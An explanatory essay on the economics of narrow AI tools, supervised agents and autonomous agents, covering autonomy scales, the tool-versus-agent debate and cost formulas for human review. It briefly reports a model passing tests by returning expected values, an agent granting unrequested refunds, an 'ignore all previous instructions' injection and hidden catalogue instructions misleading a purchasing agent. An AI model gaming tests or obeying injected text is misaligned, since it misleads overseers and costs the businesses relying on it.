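# The economics of deploying autonomous AI agents, narrow tools and human-supervised systems

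## Narrow tools, supervised agents and autonomous agents

An organisation that uses artificial intelligence has to decide how much of a job to hand over to it. A narrow tool is an AI system that does one bounded job, such as classifying, predicting or drafting, and leaves the action to a person. An autonomous agent receives a goal, chooses its own steps and carries them out without approval of each one. A supervised agent works the same way, except that a person reviews its output or its actions. The economic question is which arrangement costs least for a given piece of work, counting computing, reviewers' wages and the damage from mistakes.

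Supervision takes two forms. A human-in-the-loop system needs a person's approval before it takes consequential actions. A human-on-the-loop system acts without prior approval, while a person watches and can stop it.

People use the word "agent" to mean different things. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that vendors apply it to everything from programs that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. AI developers define it more narrowly. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* requires that a language model direct the sequence of work, which excludes simple chatbots even if they contain one. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates agents from "workflows", in which a programmer has fixed the sequence in advance and the model only fills in the steps. Economists tend to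 define agents by delegation. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define an agent as software that perceives, reasons and acts on behalf of a human "principal", much as an estate agent acts for a seller.

### One refund request, handled three ways

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a $60 kettle arrived cracked, and asks for the money back.

With a narrow tool, the shop's software passes the message to a classifier, which can be a language model. Anthropic's published sample prompt for sorting support messages requires the model to choose exactly one of three labels, including "Refund/Exchange". The software then puts the message in the refunds queue, where an employee looks up the order, decides whether to give a refund and makes any payment. If the label is wrong, the message sits in the wrong queue until somebody moves it, which annoys the customer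 but doesn't cause a mistaken payment.

A supervised agent does more of the work. It reads the message, finds the order, and checks the delivery date against the shop's refund policy. It may ask the customer for a photograph. It then proposes a refund of $60 to the original card and gives its reasons. An employee reads the proposal and approves or rejects it. The shop saves the time employees used to spend gathering facts, unless they gather them again to check the proposal.

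The autonomous agent goes through the same steps, then pays the customer and tells them the money is on its way. No employee sees the case unless someone complains or an auditor happens to pick it.

The difference between supervised and autonomous agents matters most when their instructions don't cover a case. Suppose the kettle was a gift, the person asking for the refund didn't pay for it, and the policy doesn't address this situation. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should do to the incompleteness of contracts, because nobody can write down every case beforehand. Under supervision, an employee can settle the gift question before any money moves. An autonomous agent has to settle it alone or recognise that it should ask. Shahidi and colleagues treat knowing when to act and when to defer to the principal as a central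 problem in designing agents.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot issue a refund by itself. The software around it holds the instructions, such as the refund policy, and connects the model to other systems through what developers call tools, which are functions the software can run. Some tools only read information, such as an order record, while others change something in the world by, for example, sending an email or starting a payment.

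In a typical run, the software sends the model the instructions, a description of each available tool and the customer's message. The model returns short structured text that names a tool and its inputs, such as the order lookup and the customer's order number. The software runs the lookup, adds the result to the record of the conversation and sends everything to the model again. The model then picks the next step based on the result. OpenAI describes this loop as central to how an agent functions. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, an error stops it or it reaches a limit on the number of turns.

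An agent gets results back at every turn, so it can recover from some failures. If no order matches, for example, it can ask the customer for the order number. But the same loop can carry a mistake forward, so an agent that opens the wrong order on its second turn may check the wrong delivery date on the third and refund the wrong amount on the sixth. Anthropic warns of higher costs and compounding errors with autonomous agents, and advises developers to start with the simplest system that does the job, which may not be an agent.

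Providers charge by the token, with separate rates for input and output. A token is a fragment of text, about four characters or three-quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. In late November 2026 Anthropic listed its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of ordinary length. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20, forty times as much. Tool descriptions and tool results count as input, and the accumulated record goes back to the model on every turn, though the provider discounts text it has stored from an earlier turn.

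These estimates use invented but reasonable token counts. Sorting the kettle message with Haiku 5.5, using 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens, costs a hundredth of a cent. An Opus 5.5 agent that takes six turns, reading 5,000 tokens on each and writing 2,000 in total, costs 16 cents before any discount. The agent costs 1,600 times as much, but still less than half of what the shop pays an employee for one minute at $20 an hour.

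### Autonomy as a design choice

A system's autonomy doesn't follow from its model's capability. In the refund case, the same model could sort the message, propose the refund or pay it. A shop might well choose a smaller model for the sorting, as Anthropic's guide *Ticket routing* recommends, but it would do so to save money.

The technical difference between a supervised agent and an autonomous one can be a single setting. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* includes an example of a support agent with a tool for cancelling orders. One line in the tool's definition, `needsApproval: true`, makes the agent pause for a person's decision before it cancels an order. Without that line, the same agent, running on the same model, cancels orders with no human review.

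*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from capability and from what it calls agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy and little agency, while an agent that has a dozen powerful tools but keeps checking with its user has high agency and little autonomy.

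Their scale has five levels, named after the role left to the user. The last column below applies it to the kettle.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | The refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | An employee handles the case and asks the agent to summarise the order history |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can take over at any time | The agent checks the order while the employee writes to the customer |
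| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | The agent runs the case and asks how generous to be with a loyal customer |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles it cannot clear, missing credentials or sign-off on consequential actions | The agent prepares the refund and waits for a yes |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch | The agent pays |

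To show that the levels do not depend on the model, Feng and colleagues describe the same agent at all five levels, with the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1 it suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 4 it asks for a password or confirms the format of the report. At level 5 it delivers the finished report. They grant that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for work so complex that a user's intervention would make it worse, and for closed environments where mistakes cannot affect the outside world.

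They acknowledge that the argument has a limit, because capability still influences autonomy by changing which settings are worth choosing. A shop can delete the approval line from an agent that gets one refund in five wrong, but it would be foolish to. Deleting the line takes a few seconds, so the main obstacle to removing the human has to be costs, rules or caution rather than engineering.

Scales of this kind are old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels to rate the risk of agents that companies build in-house. It traces such scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. The same label can mean different things on different scales. "Consultant" refers to the AI in the scale of Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents*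 (2026) also catalogues, but to the user in the scale of Feng and colleagues.

"Fully autonomous" also means different things in different papers. Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much of the program's flow the model controls, and reserve the top rank for systems that write and run new code of their own. They argue that nobody should build such systems, because the risk to people grows as users give up control. A refund agent that issues refunds without human help, using only the tools its developers provided, is one step below the top of their scale but at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, which measures human involvement. The latter scale is more useful for comparing costs because employers pay for that involvement. However, its level 5 includes both agents that someone watches all day and agents that nobody watches, and their wage bills are very different.

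### Approving, monitoring and checking afterwards

Human review can come before an action, during the work or after it, and the timing determines which errors it can stop.

When an action needs approval, the software described in OpenAI's documentation records the proposed action instead of executing it, saves the state of the run, and resumes from the same point once a person has approved or rejected it. The wait need not add much to the computing bill. Anthropic charges 8 cents an hour for running time on its hosted agents and stops charging while an agent waits for confirmation. The main expense is the employee's time, and the customer also has to wait. Approval can stop a bad refund before any money leaves, provided the employee actually checks it. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at level 4. One reason to expect it is automation bias, the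 tendency of people to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

Monitoring suits longer work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code, a programming agent that asks permission for each action by default. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, although an interruption only shows that somebody was watching at that moment. Monitoring is less suited to refunds, because a payment may go through in a second or two. A person monitoring the agent cannot realistically stop one bad refund, but can shut the agent off after noticing several in a row.

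Checking afterwards costs even less, because the shop can look at a sample. It can't prevent errors in the cases it examines, but it can reveal a pattern and let the shop recover losses from actions that can be reversed. Reversibility therefore matters a great deal in deciding what to let an agent do alone. OpenAI advises developers to rate every tool by whether it can change data, whether its effects can be undone, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake, and to pause the riskier ones for an automatic check or a person's review. It lists large refunds among the actions that need human oversight until developers have confidence in the agent. A shop could let the agent pay refunds under $50, require a person's approval for larger ones, such as the $60 refund for the kettle, and audit one in twenty of the small ones.

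### What the choice depends on

The choice between the arrangements depends on five quantities. One is the running cost, which is what the shop pays, mainly for computing, each time the AI attempts the task, whether or not it succeeds.

The success rate is the share of attempts that a system gets right. It tends to fall as tasks get longer, so researchers often report a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which they predict an agent will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. Two agents with the same success rate can still differ greatly in reliability, which is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system works and how bad its failures are. For example, if two agents each get 95% of refunds right, one might make small, scattered errors while the other occasionally pays out a hundred times the correct amount.

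Review cost is the cost of the human time needed to check one piece of the agent's work. For the kettle, the check might take a minute. For a legal contract or a large change to a program, it could take hours. If the reviewer has to redo the work to check it, the employer saves nothing.

Another factor is the loss per undetected error, which is the average damage when nobody catches a wrong result or action. A mistaken refund costs the shop about $60. If the same model, with the same success rate, paid suppliers' invoices instead, one error might cost thousands, and the case for review would be much stronger.

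Finally, that loss may not fall on the organisation that chose the arrangement. The shop loses money if the agent overpays, but the customer loses if it wrongly refuses a refund, and the shop may never hear about it. The cause of the error can also affect whom the shop can pursue for its losses. OpenAI gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to ignore all previous instructions and send $1,000 to the customer's account. This is misuse, meaning harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about. If an agent began granting refunds nobody had asked for because doing so closed cases faster, that would be autonomous misbehaviour, meaning harm from the system's own choice of actions that neither its developer nor its user intended. The shop loses money in both cases, but it can pursue the dishonest customer in the first and perhaps only a software supplier in the second.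 An organisation that can leave such losses with someone else has less reason to pay for review.

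## The argument that agents will displace tools, and the replies

Much of the argument about tools and agents goes back to a charity review. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, would not recommend the institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent. He thought developers could build a tool instead.

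According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then displays the result in a form the user can understand, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He argued that programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software, so they should be able to build a system that only advises, even when it is far more intelligent than its users.

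"Tool" in this debate covers more than narrow tools. The tool Karnofsky described could advise on anything, from curing a disease to running a company, as long as a person took the action.

His reasons concerned safety rather than cost. He expected disaster if anyone released a hugely powerful agent, even with a carefully chosen goal, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He did foresee that people might gradually relax their supervision. A tool that needed more data could propose how to collect it, and developers could drop the human check on steps that had proved reliable. He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that such people would be ignoring ordinary caution, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. That answer doesn't cover a careful business that wants an agent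 so that it doesn't have to pay employees to approve decisions.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, pointed out that most software already acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers leave the human out because human advice is too slow or expensive, or adds too little. Yudkowsky also doubted that approval would always be a meaningful check. If a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, the person reviewing the proposal may be unable to verify the prediction.

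These examples show that businesses often remove the human, but not that they often want agents. A memory allocator follows rules a programmer wrote and doesn't choose its own steps. The online shop could pay every refund under $20 automatically with a one-line rule. Businesses sometimes replace a tool with ordinary automation, which is cheaper and more predictable than an agent.

### Why an agent might be worth more

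In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern made a general prediction from such cases. He argued that agents have an economic advantage because they are better at acting, and that the ability to act also makes a system more intelligent. If he is right on both counts, anyone who insists on tools will fall behind in both action and intelligence.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where if a human overseer takes up half of the time needed for a decision, better software can at most double the speed. Similarly, if an employee spends nine minutes gathering the facts for a refund and one minute deciding, an AI that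 gathers the facts instantly makes the process ten times as fast. A better AI can't make it any faster, so the shop can only speed up refunds further by removing the employee.

People can also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later the software proposed moves and the human picked among them. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. He makes a similar point about flying, where human error now causes most accidents, but that evidence is weaker because accident records leave out the crashes that pilots prevented.

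This argument is based on the claim that customers want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions would usually rather be taken to the destination, and an investor would rather have the profit than the stock tip.

The strength of the argument depends on how much delay matters. A few microseconds can decide whether a high-frequency trade makes money, but a customer waiting for a shop's refund barely notices a minute. The shop can also hire a second reviewer to handle twice as many cases, which wouldn't shorten the trader's delay. The shop's incentive to remove human review therefore comes from wages, and it is only as strong as the wages saved minus the cost of the mistakes a reviewer would have caught. That cost is easy to overlook in chess, where a bad move loses only a game.

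Gwern accepts that speed brings risks. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 when its software misfired. He finds this unsurprising, because a trading firm can't keep many people in the loop and stay competitive. He also allows that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. He predicts that people will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", which is a loose condition.

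### Why acting might make a system more intelligent

Gwern's second argument begins with a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool on any problem, and better wherever acting helps, because it can always choose to only report its findings. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

He then describes how acting helps, starting with the choice of what to learn from. In a toy problem, a system has to find the cut-off on a scale from 0 to 1 that separates two classes. If it learns from random examples, it needs on the order of 1/ε of them to reduce its error to ε. A system that picks its own examples can repeatedly test the midpoint and discard half of the range, so it needs only on the order of log(1/ε). For an error of 1%, that is roughly 100 random examples compared with 7 chosen ones.

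A system can also choose how long to compute, spending more effort on hard cases than on easy ones, and it can run experiments. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman level and into positions absent from those records. Gwern contrasts this with a robot arm that learns only from a record of random movements. Hardly any of those movements would end in a successful grip, so the system needs to try things, see what nearly works and try again. He concedes that such systems are harder to build, need more computing to train and sometimes need more data.

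But a system can take many of these actions while developers are still building it. A lab can let a program choose its own examples and play millions of games against itself, then sell the result as an adviser. A Go program trained this way can suggest a move to a human as easily as it can play one. In one of Gwern's own examples, YouTube's engineers retrained its recommender to account for how each suggestion affected later viewing. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Their lead called the result the site's largest launch improvement in two years. Although the recommender was trained like an agent, it still works as a narrow tool because the viewer decides what to watch.

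Some actions do help during use. The refund agent gives better advice if it can look up the order and ask for a photograph. But it doesn't need the power to pay. A supervised agent with read-only access can get the same information while an employee controls the money. Gwern's second argument is therefore good against systems that can't look anything up, but much weaker against human approval.

*Tools want to become agents* supports Gwern's conclusion with a different argument. If someone asks a capable tool for the best plan their resources allow, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to let it do the work. A shop that asked for the cheapest way to handle refunds might be advised to let the AI handle them, though it would still have to decide whether to take that advice.

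### Bounded services and shared models

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that customers pay for particular services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability an AI could have. When customers want something new, developers have to add the ability it requires, and AI can increasingly do that work too. An economy could therefore get general capability from a growing collection of bounded services, including the service of creating new ones. Drexler sees little reason to combine them in one agent that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals. Developers can test separate components, reuse those that work and have competing systems check one another, which is harder to do within a single opaque agent.

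The services Drexler describes include agents with a bounded job, such as self-driving cars, although Gwern lists his report as a case for narrow tools winning economically. Drexler also gave a reason why supervising such agents might become cheap. When a person works out what a car should do in an unfamiliar situation, the developer can pass the lesson to the whole fleet, so the cost of the advice per car falls as the fleet grows. Similarly, one employee's ruling on refunds for gifts could settle the question for every later customer.

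Drexler expected competition to lead people to leave fast decisions, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading, to machines. He expected senior people to keep their authority over strategy, because strategy leaves time to deliberate and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer several excellent options to choose from. Amdahl's law matters little when a decision takes weeks anyway. But most paid work is neither urgent nor strategic, and Drexler's argument doesn't settle whether, for example, an employee should approve a refund.

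Language models have since weakened part of Drexler's case. He expected developers to assemble broad systems from specialised components, and thought a single general agent would add needless complexity. One language model can now translate, draft and program, so much of that breadth no longer has to be assembled. A business can still give the model a bounded job, as the shop does, and that part of Drexler's picture has held up. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with seeing before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first arrive as a set of interacting services rather than one independent agent. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler now calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity", and says people can direct it through structured workflows.

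Barak (2023), in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, separated intelligence from agency in a different way. A forklift has no aims of its own, but its driver can lift more than a champion weightlifter, and Barak thought that language models could do the same for thinking. Developers spend most of their computing, 99.9% by his estimate, on training a model to predict the next token of text. They then turn it into a chatbot or a stock-trading agent with a little extra training or a set of instructions. He argued that learning by action could not replace next-token training, because a model cannot get through trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time.

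Barak agreed that companies would build useful agents, and he did not insist on keeping people in the loop. He disagreed with Gwern about where the intelligence comes from. His rough figure was for 2023 models, and developers have since put far more computing into reinforcement learning, so the predictor's share is probably lower now. His point still matters for costs, because a supplier can use one expensive model for both tools and agents. The agent then has no great advantage in intelligence, but costs very little extra to create. A commenter on Barak's post concluded that anyone can easily turn the predictor into an agent, and that competition encourages them to.

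### Costs that the buyer may not pay

Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate in economics, argued in a Gulf Times column that agents could be cheaper for the organisations that use them and still be worse for everyone else. He preferred AI that advises people to AI that acts for them. He wrote that people learn and find purpose by making their own decisions, and that an industry that mainly pursues autonomy will automate more jobs and share the gains less widely.

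His main argument is about bargaining. Suppose a manufacturer and its supplier would both gain from a deal but must agree on a price. Human buyers seldom hold out for the lowest price the supplier could bear, partly because they value their reputation and partly because most lack the nerve. A company could train an agent never to give way, and a supplier with no other customer would have to accept its offer. If both sides had such agents, neither would yield and the deal could collapse. An adviser might recommend the same hard line, but a person would decide whether to follow it.

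This may give governments a reason to intervene, but it gives the manufacturer no reason to hold back, because the first company to use an unyielding agent gains the most from it. The line between advisers and agents is also less firm than Acemoglu suggests, since a manager can order staff to follow the adviser's price exactly, and a developer can train an agent to compromise.

Mitchell and colleagues oppose fully autonomous agents after comparing levels of autonomy against 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. For some values, more autonomy has both benefits and risks. It can save more time, for example, but can also leave a longer chain of errors to correct when the agent fails. For privacy, safety and security, the risks only rise. The step to the top level matters most, because at lower levels developers decide which functions an agent can use and can, for example, block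 it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may cause breaches that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues recommend semi-autonomous systems, and cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error.

The paper finds no clear benefit in full autonomy, even though it lists gains in efficiency and helpfulness. It draws on published research, product marketing and case studies, and does not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. In the missile example, one undetected error could be catastrophic, so the case for human control is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for household appliances.

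### What happened in programming

Programming is a good test case because its AI products began as advisers. GitHub's Copilot, launched in 2021, suggested the next line or function as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored it. Current products can take a description of a whole task, edit the files, run the tests and fix what fails. Kirgis writes in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (2026) that anyone who can describe a digital product in ordinary language, even haphazardly, can have a coding assistant build it.

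Gwern's economic argument predicted the shift from code suggestions to coding agents well. Programmers wanted working software more than suggested lines, and once a model could write a function in seconds, the person accepting each suggestion became the slow part. His argument about intelligence also gets some support, because an agent that runs tests can find and correct its mistakes. But the agent can also learn to pass the tests without doing the job. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, cites Anthropic's own report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. The page attributes the spread of agents partly to demand from users and investors and partly to training, because models tend to behave more like agents as they become more effective.

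Programmers are still involved, however. Many, like the experienced Claude Code users in Anthropic's data, have moved from approving each change to supervising whole tasks, and so from tools to supervised agents. Drexler would recognise a coding agent as a bounded service, and Barak could point out that the same model can complete a line or run the whole task. Coding agents are harder to place on Mitchell and colleagues' scale of autonomy. They write and run new code, which puts them at the top unless limits on what that code can reach make them semi-autonomous.

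Programming also suits agents unusually well. Automatic tests catch many errors, version control lets a programmer undo a bad change, and a team can review the work before releasing it to customers. An agent that pays suppliers or writes to patients has much less protection against mistakes.

### Building agents and replacing tools

The claim that people will build agents is separate from the claim that agents will replace tools for most uses, and the two need different evidence. The first is no longer in dispute, since coding products alone are enough to establish it. Even critics of agents mostly accepted it. Drexler thought developers would probably build general, self-directed agents unless somebody actively prevented them.

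The second claim is about shares, so product launches are weak evidence for or against it. People cite chess, trading and programming because machines do especially well in them. Better evidence would be what organisations choose for ordinary jobs when both tools and agents are on offer, and whether those that choose supervised agents later remove the supervisor. Counting agents isn't enough, because some of their work is new and replaces no tool, as when a shopkeeper who can't program gets an agent to build a website.

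Cost is another reason to combine agents and tools. The refund agent costs far more to run than the classifier, so a shop that owns both has good reason to run the classifier on every message and the agent only on refunds. RAND uses a world of assistive tools and a world of autonomous agents as boundary scenarios in an economic model, but a single business can have some of each. Gwern's proviso that agents must not be "considerably worse" then applies to each job separately, and whether an agent meets it may differ between a $20 refund and a $20,000 invoice, even if the same model handles both.

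## Comparing the cost of the three arrangements

The quantities that decide between the arrangements fit into a short calculation. Suppose an agent costs *c* to run and gets a task right with probability *p*. If nobody checks its work, each error costs the organisation *L* on average, so the expected cost per task is:

Autonomous agent: *c* + (1 − *p*)*L*

A reviewer adds *r* to the cost of every task, including those the agent got right. In return, the reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, and a person redoes each of those tasks at a cost of *w*. The errors that the reviewer misses still cost *L* each:

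Supervised agent: *c* + *r* + (1 − *p*)[*dw* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

Comparing the two shows that the autonomous agent is cheaper when:

*L* < *w* + *r*/((1 − *p*)*d*)

The right-hand side is the cost of finding and fixing one error. If one review in 50 finds an error and each review costs $10, the organisation spends $500 on reviews per error found, then pays someone to redo the task. The running cost cancels out because the same agent runs in both arrangements, so it matters only when the alternative is a person with a narrow tool.

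Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, similarly calculate expected loss by multiplying the chance of a failure, the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of the harm. Under their assumptions, the second factor equals the chance that the system carries out the faulty output. An approval step reduces this chance, but so does a fast off-switch. They illustrate the formula with Knight Capital's trading losses but don't test it, since they infer a 98% chance of failure from that one event and a guess at the firm's maximum exposure.

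### A worked example

Suppose the online shop has to check a supplier's monthly statement against its own orders and deliveries. An employee who costs $40 an hour takes 90 minutes, so *w* is $60. An agent does the job for $4 and gets 80% of statements right. Reviewing its work takes 15 minutes, so *r* is $10, and the reviewer catches 90% of the errors. These figures are illustrative.

The autonomous agent is then cheaper if an undetected error costs less than about $116. If a better model gets 98% of statements right, the threshold rises to about $616, because the agent makes a tenth as many errors and the shop has to pay for ten times as many reviews to find each one.

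The shop could also give the employee a narrow tool that matches the lines of the statement to orders. Suppose this cuts the cost of the employee's time by a quarter, to $45, and the tool costs 50 cents. If the employee still gets 2% of statements wrong, the expected cost is $45.50 + 0.02*L*.

| Agent's success rate | Cost of a review | Loss per undetected error | Autonomous agent | Supervised agent | Person with narrow tool |
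|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $10 | $100 | $24.00 | $26.80 | $47.50 |
| 80% | $10 | $500 | $104.00 | $34.80 | $55.50 |
| 80% | $40 | $500 | $104.00 | $64.80 | $55.50 |
| 98% | $10 | $500 | $14.00 | $16.08 | $55.50 |
| 98% | $10 | $1,000 | $24.00 | $17.08 | $65.50 |

When the agent is right 80% of the time, its reviewer misses errors in 2% of statements, the same share that the employee with the tool gets wrong, so the choice between those two arrangements doesn't depend on how much an error costs. Supervision is cheaper than the tool if a review costs less than $30.70. If a review takes an hour and costs $40, the tool is cheaper by $9.30 per statement, and supervision is never the best option. The autonomous agent is then the best choice if an error costs less than about $231, and the employee with the tool is the best choice if it costs more.

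A more accurate agent can make supervision competitive again, because the shop pays to redo less work. At 98% accuracy and $40 a review, the supervised agent costs $45.08 + 0.002*L*, slightly less than the tool.

The same formula suggests that the shop should keep approval for the cracked kettle. Suppose a one-minute check costs 33 cents and catches 90% of errors, while handling the case from scratch takes ten minutes and costs $3.33. If the agent gets 95% of refunds right, approval saves money when a mistake would cost more than about $11, and here it would cost $60. Dropping approval would save money only if the agent got more than about 99.3% of refunds right.

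The formula leaves out several things that can change the answer. Reviewers sometimes reject good work. If the statement reviewer wrongly rejected 5% of the 98% agent's correct statements, redoing them would raise the threshold from $616 to about $779. The reviewer may also become careless when errors are rare. If that cut the share of errors caught from 90% to 50%, the threshold would rise to $1,060. It would rise because the review was worth less, not because the agent was safer, so a shop with costly errors would do better to improve the review than to drop it.

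*L* is also an average, so rare disasters can dominate it. If one error in a thousand cost $1 million, that alone would add $1,000 to *L* and make review worthwhile even for the better agent. A shop that estimated *L* from a few months of ordinary mistakes would probably miss this added cost.

The other costs are easy to underestimate too. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) lists repeated attempts, test environments, security scans and rework among the costs of a programming agent that the model bill leaves out. Some of these belong in *c* and some in *r*, so a business that counts only tokens will get both wrong.

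### How much of the work to review

So far the shop has reviewed either everything or nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) considers what share of an agent's actions should go unreviewed. In its example, a purchasing agent reads a vendor's catalogue page with hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A clerk who misread one page would probably have placed one bad order.

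Their model captures this with a term for how errors spread. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h* the expected harm from an unreviewed action if errors don't spread, and β the strength of the spread. The expected cost per action, leaving out the running cost, is:

*r*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + β*a*)

If the organisation stops reviewing one more action, it saves *r*. It also adds expected harm of *h*(1 + 2β*a*). The 2 appears because the new unreviewed action is exposed to earlier errors and can also make later ones worse. Setting the saving equal to the added harm gives the cheapest unreviewed share:

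*a* = (*r* − *h*)/(2β*h*)

This applies when the result is between 0 and 1. If *h* is above *r*, the organisation should review everything. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that when *h* is below *r*, some autonomy is worthwhile but full autonomy is not, because the last unreviewed actions are the most expensive.

That conclusion doesn't follow from their formula. The last unreviewed action adds harm of *h*(1 + 2β), which can still be less than the cost of reviewing it, so full autonomy is cheapest whenever *h* is below *r*/(1 + 2β). With β at 1.5, the value they use in their examples, that threshold is a quarter of the review cost. If a review costs $10 and the expected harm is $1, reviewing everything costs $10 per action, reviewing a tenth costs about $3.12, and reviewing nothing costs $2.50.

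They also make a slip in one example, saying that an agent whose expected harm is a third of the review cost should take 78% of its actions without review. The formula gives 67%, and 78% is the answer for a ratio of 0.3.

The model can be roughly combined with the supplier statements by treating *h* as the loss that a review would prevent, minus the cost of redoing the work, or (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *w*). If errors don't spread, this gives the same $616 threshold for the 98% agent as before. If they do spread, with β at 1.5, the shop should review nothing when an error costs less than about $199, everything when it costs more than $616, and in between a share that rises with the cost of an error. But nobody has measured β or *h* in a real deployment, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge.

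Their formula also treats all actions alike, but a shop can often tell which ones are risky, and reviewing only those can be cheaper than reviewing everything or nothing. Suppose 90% of statements are routine and the agent gets 99% of them right, while the other 10% are unusual and it gets only 89% right. Overall, it's right 98% of the time. If errors don't spread and each costs $300, reviewing everything costs $15.68 per statement, reviewing nothing costs $10.00, and reviewing only the unusual statements costs $8.62.

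*The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) proposes a rule for using a company's own records to decide when an agent should hand a case to a person. A person takes over when the company has seen too few similar situations, when past cases went several different ways from that point, or when a lot of money is at stake. The paper's cost formula adds the extra expense of each handover to a penalty for each error the agent makes alone.

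They tested the approach on a multinational's purchasing log of 251,734 cases, training a simulated agent on the earlier 80% and testing it on the rest. The agent always chose the most common next step. That step's past frequency predicted the agent's accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points on average. This is encouraging, but a language model can fail in ways that purchasing records don't show. The test also counted a step as correct if it matched the log, so the agent would have scored well for repeating the company's mistakes.

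The shop must also measure its agent's accuracy before it can use any of these formulas, which takes expert time. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) shows that the number of expert evaluations needed rises with the inverse square of the margin between the agent's quality and the required standard. An agent that clears the standard by one percentage point needs about four times as many evaluations as one that clears it by two. A better agent therefore saves money on testing as well as on errors. The shop pays for this testing only before deployment, so the cost per task is small for a large operation but could be prohibitive for a small one.

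Reviewers can also run out of time. Bhati cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 programmers, in which autonomous agents increased the number of code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. He attributes the gap to later stages such as review and testing, which didn't speed up as much. If an agent produces 100 statements a day and the shop's only reviewer can check 32, checking one statement leaves another unchecked, and the true cost of the review is the resulting loss. The shop can hire another reviewer, leave more work unreviewed or slow the agent down.

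### What the task model leaves out

Economists often study automation one task at a time. In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) model an economy in which machines take over tasks from people while new tasks appear in which people have an advantage. In *When should we let an autonomous AI agent do the work?*, Liebau (2026) summarises the rule as automating a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. He objects that this comparison omits the cost of checking the result.

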